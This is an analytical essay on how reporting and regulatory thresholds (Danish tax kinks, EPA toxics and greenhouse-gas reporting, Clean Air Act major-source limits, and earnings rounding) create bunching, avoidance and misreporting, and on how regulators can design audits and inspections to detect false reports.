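Suppose the higher tax rate starts at 320,000 kroner. A business owner makes 360,000 in one year and 280,000 in the next. She leaves 40,000 in the business in the first year and takes it out in the second, so she reports 320,000 both times. If the rate is 13 percentage points higher above that point, she saves 5,200 kroner. A researcher who looked at each year separately would count her twice among the people who had adjusted their income to the tax, although she earned as much as she would have without it.

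Income shifting also changes an owner's accounts for other years. In *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment*, le Maire and Schjerning (2013) extended Saez's formula to allow for income that people move between years. This correction lowered the estimated elasticity of taxable income among self-employed Danes from 0.43–0.53 to 0.14–0.20, because more than half of their bunching came from shifting income.

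This helps to explain why most of the bunching among the self-employed remained after the Danish audits. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their shares can't simply be added together. But if evasion caused about a third of the bunching and lawful shifting caused more than half, very few self-employed Danes can have reached the kink by working less.

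## Pollution and greenhouse-gas reporting thresholds

Danish business owners file tax returns whether their income is above or below a tax kink, so economists can count people on both sides. In pollution law, the duty to report often begins at the threshold, so the authority receives reports only from plants above it.

Reporting rules that exempt plants below a threshold remove half of the evidence that plants are avoiding it. Suppose plants had to report only if they emitted 100 tons or more. A researcher could still count 30 reports between 100 and 110 tons where she expected 60. But she couldn't see whether there were 30 extra plants between 95 and 100 tons, so she wouldn't know whether the missing plants had moved there, closed, or never existed. The manager of a plant that emits 104 tons could also avoid the rule without making up a number. She could file nothing, and the authority couldn't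 distinguish her plant from one that emits 99.

How much anyone can see below the line differs between programmes:

| Programme | Quantity that counts | Threshold | What the authority receives from a plant just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of a chemical handled in a year | 25,000 or 10,000 | Nothing |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted in a year | 25,000 | Nothing, unless the plant was recently above the line |
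| California's cap-and-trade system | Tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted in a year | 25,000 | An emissions report, down to 10,000 tonnes |
| Clean Air Act rules for major sources | Potential to emit | 100 tons, or 25 or 10 in some areas with very dirty air | Usually a permit that states its potential to emit |

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American factories have had to tell the EPA each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The threshold depends on how much of the chemical a plant handles, though, and not on how much it releases. A plant has to report a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent. (Some especially dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds.)

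A plant that cleans its machines with 9,900 pounds of solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to report, but a plant that puts 30,000 pounds of the same solvent into cans of paint and spills 50 pounds does.

Most plants use their purchase records, corrected for changes in stock, to work out whether they are above the reporting threshold. The EPA sent surveyors to factories to repeat these calculations for the reporting years 1987, 1988, 1994 and 1995. Overall, plants had reached the right answer for more than 90 percent of the chemicals they used.

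That overstates compliance, because most of the chemicals were below the threshold and needed no form. In the 1987 survey, which covered all kinds of manufacturing, plants had failed to file for about 8 percent of the chemicals above the threshold. In 1994 the figure was about 16 percent for makers of paint and of inorganic chemicals. These shares are rough because the surveys found few errors.

Most of the errors look unintentional. One paint manufacturer reported its xylene but overlooked the ethylbenzene that made up 15 percent of the product it had bought. Another assumed it used too little of a thinner to reach the threshold, although its purchase records showed it was well above. For 1994 and 1995 together, the surveyors found 18 missing forms and 36 forms that plants didn't need to file, so the errors more often went against the plant's interest, unlike those on Danish tax returns.

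Some companies filed unnecessary forms as a precaution. One chemical manufacturer kept reporting its use of xylene after that use fell below the threshold, because it feared that stopping would attract an audit.

The surveyors relied on information from the plants, so a manager who hid some invoices could have passed the check. They also didn't publish how far above the threshold the unreported chemicals were. If plants were deliberately staying out of the inventory, we would expect many missing forms for chemicals slightly over the threshold and few unnecessary forms for chemicals slightly under it.

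### Declines that come from missing forms

The threshold can distort the inventory even when every plant obeys the rules. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of solvent one year and 9,800 the next, and half of it evaporates each year. Its releases fall by about 6 percent, from 5,200 pounds to 4,900, but they drop to zero in the public data because the plant no longer uses enough solvent to have to report.

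This matters because people have judged the programme by its totals. In a paper in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the political scientists Kraft, Abel and Stephan quote the agency calling the inventory a "tremendously successful program", based on a dramatic fall in reported releases since the late 1980s. They also list reasons for caution about the totals, including changes to the reporting system and the widespread use of estimates.

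Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, measured the effect of the reporting threshold in Massachusetts. The state is a good place to study this because its law also makes plants report how much of each chemical they use, which shows how close they are to the threshold. Bennear found that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report.

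The 40 percent is a maximum because a plant that stops filing may have cut its use to 9,900 pounds or to zero. If it cut to zero, the whole decline is real. Even at the maximum, most of the reported decline had other causes.

The effect on comparisons between plants may be worse. Bennear estimates that analysts who ignore the threshold put plants in the wrong quartile of environmental performance up to 45 percent of the time. Random assignment would be wrong 75 percent of the time. A community that used such a ranking to compare its local factory with others could easily be misled, even if every plant had reported honestly.

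Changes to the reporting rules can also let a facility stop reporting a chemical without using less of it. In the 1990s the EPA removed acetone from the Toxics Release Inventory list and decided that only 10 percent of ammonia dissolved in water counts towards the reporting threshold. A paper mill that used 90,000 pounds of dissolved ammonia then had to count only 9,000, which was below the threshold, so it could stop reporting ammonia.

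### The 25,000-tonne line for greenhouse gases

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected emissions figures since 2010. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) describes the main groups that have to report. The largest is industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases have to report if their products would release that much when customers use them. Sites in a few industries, such as cement, have to report whatever their size.

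CO2 equivalent puts different gases on one scale:

CO2 equivalent = sum over the gases of (tonnes emitted × global warming potential)

A gas's global warming potential is the warming that a tonne of it causes over a century, compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The EPA updated these multipliers in an April 2024 rule, listed in its *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, raising methane's from 25 to 28. A site that emits 900 tonnes of methane and nothing else therefore went from 22,500 to 25,200 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, crossing the reporting threshold without emitting any more gas.

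Unlike the toxics inventory, this programme requires some plants to keep reporting after they fall below the threshold. A site that has started to report can stop only after five years in a row below 25,000 tonnes, or three in a row below 15,000. The data therefore include reports of 24,000 tonnes, but only from sites that once reached the threshold. A researcher who compared the number of reports on each side of the threshold would find too few below it, even if the threshold had no effect on anyone.

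The exit rule also changes the incentive to lie. A manager who reports 24,900 tonnes instead of 25,100 gains nothing that year, and she would have to keep underreporting for five years before the site could stop reporting. It's easier for the owner of a site that has never reported to continue filing nothing.

A facility has little to gain by staying below a reporting threshold, since crossing it brings only paperwork and publicity. EPA (2025) estimated that ending most of the greenhouse-gas reporting programme would save companies $303 million a year, including $256 million for the oil and gas industry. The other $47 million is roughly $10,000 a year for each site in the remaining industries.

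The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a methane fee for oil and gas sites that report more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The fee would have given sites slightly above this reporting threshold a strong reason to report less. In March 2025, Congress overturned the rule that implemented the fee, and it later postponed the fee itself until 2034.

### Moving emissions to plants that don't report

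Publicity alone can change what companies do. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang found that after the greenhouse-gas reporting programme began, American power plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent compared with plants that didn't. Plants that don't have to report are usually missing from the data, but federal energy statistics cover the fuel use of many small power plants.

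Part of this was a shift between plants. Companies that owned both kinds lowered emission rates at the plants that reported and raised them at the exempt ones. An invented company shows how this can work:

| | Electricity (megawatt-hours) | Emissions before (tonnes) | Emissions after (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that reports | 100,000 | 50,000 | 47,000 |
| Exempt plant | 20,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
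| Both together | 120,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 |

The company might do this by burning its cleaner fuel at the first plant and its dirtier fuel at the second. Its publicly reported emissions fall by 6 percent while its total emissions stay the same. This is avoidance, and it leaves no bunching because neither plant is near 25,000 tonnes.

### California's two thresholds

California avoids much of the visibility problem because it uses two thresholds. Industrial plants must report their emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, but they join the state's cap-and-trade system only at 25,000. A plant in that system needs an allowance for every tonne it emits, including the first 25,000, so the higher threshold is a notch. At $30 an allowance, a plant emitting 25,000 tonnes would need $750,000 worth of allowances. The state gives many plants a large share of their allowances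 free, which makes the actual jump in cost smaller.

Reports cluster just below 25,000 tonnes. Plants on both sides of this threshold must report, so missing data below it can't explain the cluster, though it could in the federal programme. The cluster may still include real cuts, avoidance and false figures.

The state's verification rules make false reporting harder to rule out. An accredited outside verifier has to check the reports of plants in the cap-and-trade system, but most plants below 25,000 tonnes don't need one. A manager who reports 24,900 tonnes instead of 25,400 therefore avoids paying for allowances and also avoids review by the verifier, who is the person most likely to notice the false figure. Fuel bills would be a good way to check the figure, because carbon dioxide from burning gas is almost exactly proportional to the amount burned, and the supplier has its own record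 of that amount.

California's data also can't be used to detect clustering just below 10,000 tonnes, because plants that stay under that threshold to avoid reporting aren't included.

### Potential to emit

The Clean Air Act's threshold for a "major source" is different again, because it depends on a plant's potential to emit and not on what the plant emitted last year. In the simplest case,

potential to emit = highest emissions per hour × hours per year the permit allows

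Without a limit on operating hours, the calculation of a plant's potential to emit uses all 8,760 hours in a year. A hypothetical plant that emits 0.02 tons an hour therefore has a potential to emit of about 175 tons. It is a major source under the 100-ton threshold even if it runs for only 1,750 hours and emits 35 tons.

The owner can change this by asking for a stricter permit. If she accepts a binding limit of 4,950 operating hours a year, the plant's potential to emit falls to 99 tons. The plant is then a synthetic minor source, meaning one that would be major without enforceable limits. The permit may also cap the plant's fuel or paint use, or require it to run a filter. A plant whose design keeps it below the threshold without such limits is an ordinary minor source.

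Being a major source is expensive. In areas that break federal air limits, a new or expanding major source must match the lowest emission rate achieved by similar plants and pay for pollution cuts elsewhere to offset its own emissions. Major sources also renew their permits more often.

A synthetic minor source can fit any of the three responses to a threshold. An owner who installs a filter to qualify has made a real change. An owner who never meant to run more than 1,750 hours and accepts a limit of 4,950 gives up only some flexibility and does not reduce emissions, which is avoidance. An owner who accepts the limit, runs for 6,000 hours and records 4,950 is misreporting.

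### 46,348 facilities

*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) is the largest study of this threshold. The researchers collected the potential to emit of 46,348 facilities from permits in nine states, mostly from the 1990s to the early 2020s, for a total of 426,968 yearly observations. A facility is a major source if even one pollutant is over the threshold, so they classified each facility by the pollutant with the highest potential to emit relative to the threshold. That pollutant was volatile organic compounds, the fumes from things like solvents and fuels, in 40 percent of the data. Particles and nitrogen oxides accounted for about a quarter each.

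About half of the data come from Illinois and only 2 percent from California, so the results reflect some states more than others. The 100-ton threshold applies to 82 percent of the data. A 25-ton threshold for areas with very polluted air applies to another 15 percent, and the 10-ton threshold of the air district around Los Angeles applies to 2 percent.

Ozaltun and colleagues found substantial bunching below these thresholds. Bunching at all three is better evidence of a response to the law than bunching at any one. Engineers might favour figures just under 100 tons because it is a round number, but that wouldn't explain why facilities gather below 25 tons where the legal threshold is 25 and below 10 where it is 10.

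Bunching in potential to emit doesn't establish their claim that "many large firms shrink to avoid regulation", because an owner can reduce potential to emit without reducing anything else. For example, their data include a 2019 permit change in which ExxonMobil removed some emission sources from the permit of a chemical plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, because it had permanently shut down the rubber production they belonged to. The change lowered the plant's potential to emit, but the closed units were already emitting nothing.

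### What false figures would look like

Engineers, often the owner's consultants, calculate a facility's potential to emit by going through its equipment piece by piece. Ozaltun and colleagues describe the result as "hard, not impossible to manipulate strategically". As a check, they compared it with actual emissions from state inventories. Facilities within 20 tons of a threshold typically emitted between about 6 and 16 tons a year, or roughly 18 to 22 percent of their potential to emit.

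To see what this comparison can reveal, take the invented plant with a potential to emit of 175 tons and actual emissions of 35. The owner wants the permit to say 99. She has several ways to get there:

| What the owner does | True emissions (tons) | Reported emissions (tons) | Stated potential to emit (tons) | Reported emissions as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 35 | 175 | 20 percent |
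| Installs a filter that removes 43 percent | 20 | 20 | 99 | 20 percent |
| Accepts a limit of 4,950 hours, still runs 1,750 | 35 | 35 | 99 | 35 percent |
| Understates the hourly rate in the permit only | 35 | 35 | 99 | 35 percent |
| Understates the hourly rate in both documents | 35 | 20 | 99 | 20 percent |

If many owners understated their potential to emit but reported their emissions truthfully, the share in the last column would be unusually high just below the threshold and drop back above it. This pattern is a possible sign of understatement, but lawful limits on hours also produce it, as the third row shows. An owner who uses the same false hourly rate for both figures doesn't produce the pattern, because the error cancels out when one figure is divided by the other.

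The last case is a serious gap, because state inventories rely heavily on the facilities' own figures. Solvent fumes are especially hard to measure, so plants usually estimate them, and an owner would naturally use the same estimate in both places.

The comparison still limits how much underreporting could have occurred. The average share stays between roughly 18 and 22 percent on both sides, so any jump at the threshold is at most about four percentage points. If a large proportion of the facilities just below the line had underreported by as much as the one in the example, which reported 99 tons instead of 175, the average there would be clearly higher. Smaller false cuts could easily go unnoticed. A facility that reports 99 tons instead of 120 raises its own share only from 20 to 24 percent, and averaging it with honest facilities makes the increase even smaller.

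Researchers could use permits to separate the third row from the fourth. A limit on hours has to appear in the permit, so they could exclude the synthetic minor sources and look only at facilities that claim to be small by design. A high share of these facilities just below the threshold would be much harder to explain innocently. Emissions above the stated potential would be even stronger evidence, because either the permit is wrong or the facility has broken it.

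To detect the case in the fifth row, researchers need an emissions figure that the owner didn't calculate from the same hourly rate, such as a measurement taken in the chimney or, for a few gases, by satellite. A warning sign would be reported emissions that are too low for a plant's inputs, mostly at plants just below the threshold. Ozaltun and colleagues are matching their facilities to confidential census records of output and inputs, which may make it possible to check for this.

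### How far facilities come down

Ozaltun and colleagues also use the bunching to estimate how much the rules cost. In their model, a minor source faces one price for each ton of pollution, through the standards it has to meet. A major source faces a higher price and a fixed cost as well. If P is the potential to emit, the number of facilities per ton is proportional to

P^(γ − 1) below the threshold

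T × P^(γ − 1) above it

Here γ, estimated at −0.517, describes how quickly facilities become rarer as they get larger. T, estimated at 0.867, is below 1 if the higher price leads major sources to cut back. The smallest facility that accepts major-source status has a potential to emit of about 124 tons, so apart from random error the model predicts no facilities between 100 and 124 tons.

From these numbers one can work out how large the bunching facilities would otherwise have been. The facility at 124 tons has already cut back because of the higher price. As a minor source it would have chosen

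124 × T^(1/γ) = 124 × 1.32 = about 163 tons

A facility with a potential to emit just under 163 tons prefers to reduce it to the 100-ton threshold. The model therefore implies that, without the threshold, the facilities at 100 tons would have had a potential to emit of 100 to 163 tons, and that the largest of them cut it by almost 40 percent.

That would be a very large response if it meant 40 percent less pollution, as the model assumes. The model treats potential to emit as a fixed multiple of actual emissions, so an owner can't lower one without lowering the other. But facilities near the threshold emit only about a fifth of their potential. One with a potential of 163 tons probably emits about 33, so it could accept a limit of 99 tons without cutting back its operations.

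If many owners did that, the model overstates both how much pollution the threshold prevents and how much the rules cost, because a limit an owner never expects to reach is a cheap way to avoid the rules. The comparison with actual emissions is evidence against very large cuts made only on paper at most facilities, but it doesn't show how common such cuts are.

The model's random error is also a little odd, because an owner who accepts a permit limit of 99 tons knows that her facility is below the 100-ton threshold. In the model, the error typically moves a facility's potential to emit by about 8 percent in either direction, so about half of the facilities that aim for 100 tons end up above the threshold.

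The cost estimates are preliminary. In one calculation, the price that regulation places on pollution is about $360 a ton for nitrogen oxides, $1,800 for volatile organic compounds and $3,000 for particles. The study's summary gives about $1,000 for volatile organic compounds, followed by a question mark. Ozaltun and colleagues plan to simulate other policies, such as moving the threshold or treating every facility as minor, but had no results from these simulations in September 2025.

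### Fewer checks below the line

Ozaltun and colleagues built an index of enforcement from evaluations, certifications, violations and penalties, and found that it was about half a standard deviation higher for major sources than for minor ones. Part of this difference is automatic, because the law requires major sources to certify every year that they comply with their permits. But if inspectors also visit major sources more often, an owner who understates her potential to emit gets both lighter rules and a lower chance of being caught.

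Honest owners may also want less attention, as with the Spanish firms that stayed below €6 million in revenue. The enforcement gap therefore helps explain the bunching, but it doesn't show that anyone lied.

### New freedom to become a minor source

A separate part of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and mercury. A facility is a major source under that part if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of these pollutants or 25 tons of all of them combined. For many years, the EPA held that a facility that was major when a standard took effect had to follow that standard permanently, even if it later cut its emissions. A 2020 rule let facilities reclassify at any time, and a 2024 rule took this option away from some of them.

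Congress cancelled the 2024 rule, and the EPA's amendments restoring the earlier text took effect on 2 January 2026. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) explains that any major source can again move to the less strict category, whichever hazardous-pollutant standard applies to it.

If facilities that the 2024 rule had locked in now accept limits just below 10 or 25 tons, researchers could compare their emissions before and after to see how many really cut pollution. A facility that becomes a synthetic minor source might instead emit more than before. If a strict standard had held it to 3 tons, and the lighter rules require only that it stay below 10, it could switch off some of its controls and still comply with its permit.

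### The future of the federal greenhouse-gas programme

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. For the remaining category, oil and gas, it proposed to end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the rest of the industry until 2034.

The proposal wasn't final by mid-October 2026, according to *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026). Meanwhile, EPA has twice postponed the reports on 2025 emissions, which were originally due on 31 March 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October. A second rule, issued on 8 October, moved it to 10 March 2027, according to a notice from EPA (2026). EPA says in the notice that the delay gives it more time to consider comments on the proposal,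 and lets companies benefit if it changes what they have to report for 2025.

Companies must therefore still report, but they have reason to think that the duty may end before they have to file. If it does, this programme will have as little data on large plants above 25,000 tonnes as it already has on small ones. Some data would still be collected elsewhere. Many power plants have to measure their carbon dioxide under other federal rules, and Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes states that are extending their own programmes. Those states can choose their own thresholds, and one that copies California can collect reports from facilities well below the threshold for the expensive duties.

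## Directing audits at those who report just below

A regulator that collects reports from both sides of a threshold still has to decide which to check, and the cluster just below the threshold is an obvious place to start. Suppose 1,000 parties report figures in a narrow band below the threshold, where the regulator would expect 700 without the threshold. Suppose also that a third of the 300 extra reports are false, and that 2 percent of all other reports are false, both inside and outside the band. The band then contains 100 + 14 = 114 false reports.

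About 11 percent of audits in this band find a false report, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. To catch ten false reports, inspectors need about 88 audits inside the band or 500 outside it. But of every 100 parties they audit in the band, 89 are honest. About 20 of those lawfully reduced their actual figure to get below the threshold, and the other 69 would have reported the same figure without it. Even if all 300 extra reports were false, more than two-thirds of the audits in the band would reach honest parties.

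Checking reports against a second source makes audits much more likely to find false ones. Suppose fuel records look suspicious for 80 percent of the false reports in the band and 10 percent of the true ones. That would be about 91 false reports and 89 true ones, so about half the audits of suspicious reports would find a false one.

### Audit rules that depend on the report

The success rate is a poor measure of an audit rule, because the rule also changes what people report. In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1985) studied this effect under a cutoff rule, where the tax authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more.

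Suppose the authority audits everyone who reports less than 40,000 dollars. Someone who earns 30,000 reports 30,000, because an auditor would discover any lower figure. Someone who earns 90,000 reports 40,000, pays tax on that amount and is not audited. The audits therefore reach only honest people and catch no evaders, but they make everyone pay tax on at least 40,000 dollars or their whole income, whichever is less. Reinganum and Wilde showed that when the tax and the fine are fixed sums, a cutoff serves the authority at least as well as auditing at random.

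However, the authority has to keep its promise to audit low reports. Once the reports are in, it knows that the low ones are true and could save money by cancelling the audits. If taxpayers expect it to cancel, they will report less. In a second paper, *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986), Reinganum and Wilde let the authority decide whom to audit after it has seen the reports. The chance of an audit then falls steadily as reported income rises.

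Oddly, the authority in that model can work out each person's true income from the false report. Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein (1994), in *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, removed this feature by adding people who always tell the truth. A report of 40,000 dollars may then come from an honest person who earned 40,000 or from an evader who earned 60,000, and the authority can't tell which. This is much closer to the position of an inspector looking at a cluster of reports just below a threshold.

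### When everyone knows the band

Someone who evades income tax saves more the less income she reports, but a plant at a notch gains no more from reporting 60 tons than from reporting 99. A manager who intends to lie will therefore report whichever figure below the threshold is safest. If she knows that inspectors only check reports between 95 and 100 tons, she will report slightly less than 95.

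How far down she is willing to go depends on how much riskier a bigger lie is. Take the invented plants again, with a 100-ton limit and a filter that costs 60,000 dollars a year, and assume that they can't cheaply cut their emissions. If inspectors catch a manager with a false figure, she has to pay for the filter and a fine of 240,000 dollars, which makes 300,000 in total. Lying pays if

chance of getting caught × 300,000 < 60,000

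so a 20 percent chance is enough to deter her. Apart from any audit, her fuel records may give her away. Say that each ton she hides adds 2 percentage points to the chance of getting caught. If there are 10 plants for every ton between 90 and 100, and 500 plants below 90, four possible audit rules compare as follows:

| Reports that inspectors audit | Audits per year | True emissions of plants that still gain by lying |
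|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of reports from 95 to 100 tons | About 13 | 100 to 105 tons |
| The same, plus 5 percent of all lower reports | 40 | 100 to 102.5 tons |
| 25 percent of reports from 90 to 100 tons | 25 | None |
| 20 percent at 100 tons, falling evenly to zero at 90 | 10 | None |

Under the first rule, a manager whose plant emits 103 tons reports just under 95. Hiding 8 tons gives her a 16 percent chance of getting caught, which is too low to deter her. Random audits of 5 percent of the lower reports raise that chance to 21 percent, which is enough to deter her. But they require 27 extra audits, and a manager whose plant emits 101 tons still lies.

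The last rule is the cheapest because it wastes nothing. For each ton further down that a manager reports, her chance of an audit falls by 2 points, but the risk from her fuel records rises by 2 points. No false figure is safer than any other. In general, the rule is

audit rate at report r = B / (B + F) − s × (L − r)

where B is what the party gains by staying below the threshold L, F is the fine, and s is the extra risk from hiding one more unit. The regulator can publish this rule without weakening it, since knowing it doesn't help anyone to find a safer figure.

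A regulator rarely knows s. If each hidden ton adds only 1 percentage point, a manager just over the limit can report 90 tons at a risk of 10 percent, and false reports will collect there. Inspectors who audited only the band from 90 to 100 would find fewer and fewer false reports and might conclude that everyone had become honest. Random audits below the band are an expensive deterrent in this example, but they would reveal the mistake, which audits in the band can't do.

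Getting that information takes many audits. If 2 percent of reports outside the band are usually false, 200 random audits will find about four. If plants move their false reports from the band to below it and the rate doubles, 200 audits will find about eight, and the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase with an ordinary statistical test, a regulator needs about 1,100 random audits before the change and as many after it. An agency with a few hundred plants would do better to concentrate its random audits just under the lower edge of the band, where the displaced false reports are most likely to be.

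### Inspecting plants with limits just below the line

The EPA recommends a band of this kind for air pollution. In *Issuance of the Clean Air Act Stationary Source Compliance Monitoring Strategy*, Hindin (2016) asks state and local agencies, which do most of the inspecting, to regularly evaluate major sources and a subset of synthetic minor sources (plants that would be major without the limits in their permits). The EPA recommends a full evaluation every two years for most major sources and every five years for SM-80s, the synthetic minor sources with a potential to emit of at least 80 percent of the major-source threshold. Where the threshold is 100 tons, the band runs from 80 tons up to 100.

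The EPA chose 80 percent to make sure agencies regularly check plants close to the threshold. A plant is in the band if its permit allows emissions in that range, even if it emits far less. In a full evaluation, which doesn't always require a visit, an inspector goes through the plant's reports and operating logs, checks its pollution controls and, if there's no other way to establish compliance, measures its chimney emissions.

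An agency that follows the recommended frequencies evaluates half of the major sources in a year, a fifth of the SM-80s, and none of the plants with lower limits unless it chooses to. So an owner who gets her plant just below the threshold reduces her chance of an inspection, although in the example above that is where the chance should be highest. The EPA has other reasons to inspect major sources more often, since they can pollute more and have more rules to follow. But the schedule isn't well designed to catch plants that falsely claim to be small.

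Leaving the band is also easy, because most facilities near the threshold emit far less than their potential. The owner of a plant that emits 20 tons could accept a limit of 79 tons instead of 99 without having to change how the plant operates. This would be lawful, and harmless if the plant kept to the lower limit.

A more serious gap is that the band covers only synthetic minors. If an owner understates her plant's hourly emissions so that it appears to be below 100 tons by design, without any special limits, the plant isn't an SM-80 and falls outside the group that inspectors are supposed to check.

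### Limits that an inspector can't check

An inspector checks whether an SM-80 keeps to the limits in its permit, so the inspection's usefulness depends on how well those limits are written. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting to Assure Permits Adhere* (2021) examined 30 permits for 16 synthetic minor plants that extract natural gas, half in Colorado and half in Oklahoma. It found that 23 of the permits did not fully follow the EPA's guidance on writing enforceable limits.

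The permits contained 523 limits, and the auditors found four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Number of limits |
|---|---|
| No adequate evidence for the figures behind the limit | 96 |
| Too little monitoring to show that pollution controls work as well as assumed | 55 |
| No stated method for checking compliance (Oklahoma only) | 26 |
| A time period that departs from the guidance | 25 |

Many of the limits depend on devices that burn off fumes before they escape. In 20 cases, the permit assumed that a device removed at least 95 percent of the pollution, but neither the permit nor its supporting documents gave evidence for this. A small error in that figure can double the amount that escapes. Suppose a plant's tanks would release 1,800 tons of fumes a year without controls. If the device destroys 95 percent, 90 tons escape and the plant is a minor source. If it destroys only 90 percent, 180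 tons escape. The owner may believe the 95 percent figure, and if nobody tests the device, an inspector who reads the records will believe it too.

The EPA Office of Inspector General points out that if a permit doesn't specify which calculation method to use, an owner whose usual method puts the plant over its limit can switch to a more favourable one.

Colorado and Oklahoma had fully evaluated all 16 plants on schedule. The inspections met the EPA's targets, but for many of the limits they couldn't have shown whether a plant was really below the threshold. These figures don't describe the whole country, because the auditors chose one industry in two states that have many such plants. The auditors also didn't measure emissions, so all 16 plants may truly have been minor.

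The problem could be large, since the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019 and only 12,282 major ones. The EPA did not routinely review synthetic minor permits. Staff in one regional office told the auditors that headquarters had directed them to focus on major sources.

### Texas and southern California

An agency also has to know which plants are in the band. A second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024), examined the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers the Los Angeles area. They were the only two large agencies that had reported no SM-80s.

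Texas keeps no list of SM-80s, so the auditors searched 167 of its roughly 66,000 files on minor sources. They found 18 plants that seemed to have met the definition of an SM-80 at some point. State inspectors had not visited 11 of these between 2017 and 2022.

Nobody knows how many more there are. In 2006 the EPA's regional office put the number in Texas at about 200. If the auditors' files were typical of the two kinds of permit they came from, the number would be around 6,000. But the auditors didn't pick the files at random, and some of the plants may no longer qualify, so the higher estimate isn't reliable. The wide gap between the estimates mainly shows that regulators can't say much about the size of this band without tracking it.

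South Coast gave the auditors a spreadsheet in which 109 plants had a potential to emit of at least 80 percent of the threshold. It had not inspected 27 of them between 2016 and 2021, and had last visited two of those in 2008. The district denies that any of the 109 are SM-80s. It calls them "conditionally exempt" under its own permit system, which is older than the federal one. The auditors asked the district several times to explain the difference, but never received an adequate answer. In 2016 the EPA's permit staff reviewed 14 South Coast permits and concluded that ten belonged to SM-80s, but its enforcement staff continued to accept that the district had none.

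The EPA's regional office also disputes the numbers. Its database lists 41 of the 109 plants as closed, including nine of the 27 that South Coast had missed. But South Coast recorded inspections at five of those nine plants years after they had supposedly closed, so at least one set of records is wrong.

The EPA Office of Inspector General concludes that the missed inspections weakened deterrence and may have exposed people to more pollution. The EPA disagrees, saying that the two agencies used their discretion to check small plants in other ways and that the audit contains no evidence for this conclusion. The EPA has a point, because the auditors didn't examine whether any plant had exceeded its limits or how thorough the completed inspections were. But agencies that don't identify these plants can't show that their other checks cover them.

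### The EPA's response

Much of the dispute is about whether the EPA can require any of this. The 2016 guidance isn't legally binding. When the EPA recommended in 2013 that Texas identify its SM-80s, the state refused, saying the Clean Air Act doesn't directly require it. The EPA didn't raise the matter in its next review of Texas, in 2017, and a Texas manager told the auditors that the state took this as acceptance. The EPA's lawyers knew of no provision that lets the agency force states to inspect SM-80s, though they thought it could try to create one through a new regulation.

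Uhlmann, Nance and Guzman (2024), in *Response to the Office of Inspector General Final Report*, promised on the EPA's behalf to determine the extent of its authority by April 2025 and to clarify the definition of an SM-80 by October 2025. South Coast would then have to supply a list. For Texas, the EPA would work on a list only if it found that it had the authority to require one and considered this appropriate.

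As inspector general, O'Donnell (2024) accepted the plan in *Response to Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report* and declared all nine recommendations "resolved". The word is misleading to an outsider, because in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) it means that the two sides have agreed on what to do but the EPA hasn't finished doing it.

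Three of the nine recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They include the South Coast list, which wasn't due until October 2026. The Texas list is no longer open, but the inspector general doesn't say whether Texas now has a list or the EPA decided not to require one. Four of the five recommendations from 2021 were also open. One of these is that the EPA review a sample of synthetic minor permits from different industries at least every five years. If the EPA drew that sample at random, it would get its first reliable estimate of how many plants with these permits have limits that nobody can check.

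### Earnings that round up too often

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, has used a similar idea to find suspicious companies rather than suspicious reports. American companies round their quarterly profit per share to the nearest cent, so a company that earns 14.4 cents announces 14 and one that earns 14.5 announces 15. For a company with 100 million shares, that 0.1-cent difference is only $100,000 of profit, but the extra cent announced can decide whether the company meets stock analysts' forecasts.

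If managers did not adjust earnings per share, the figure in cents would have a 4 right after the decimal point about one time in ten. Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko found in *Quadrophobia* (2009) that fours were rarer than that, which suggests that some companies raise their reported earnings just enough to round up to the next cent. The SEC later began to screen company data for signs of managed earnings.

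A company files four reports a year, so its history can reveal misreporting, but a suspicious history can also arise by chance. A company that reports honestly for ten years has about a 1.5 percent chance of having no 4 in its 40 quarters, so about 60 of 4,000 honest companies would have that record. Managers can also change the figure lawfully, for example by postponing an advertising campaign until the next quarter.

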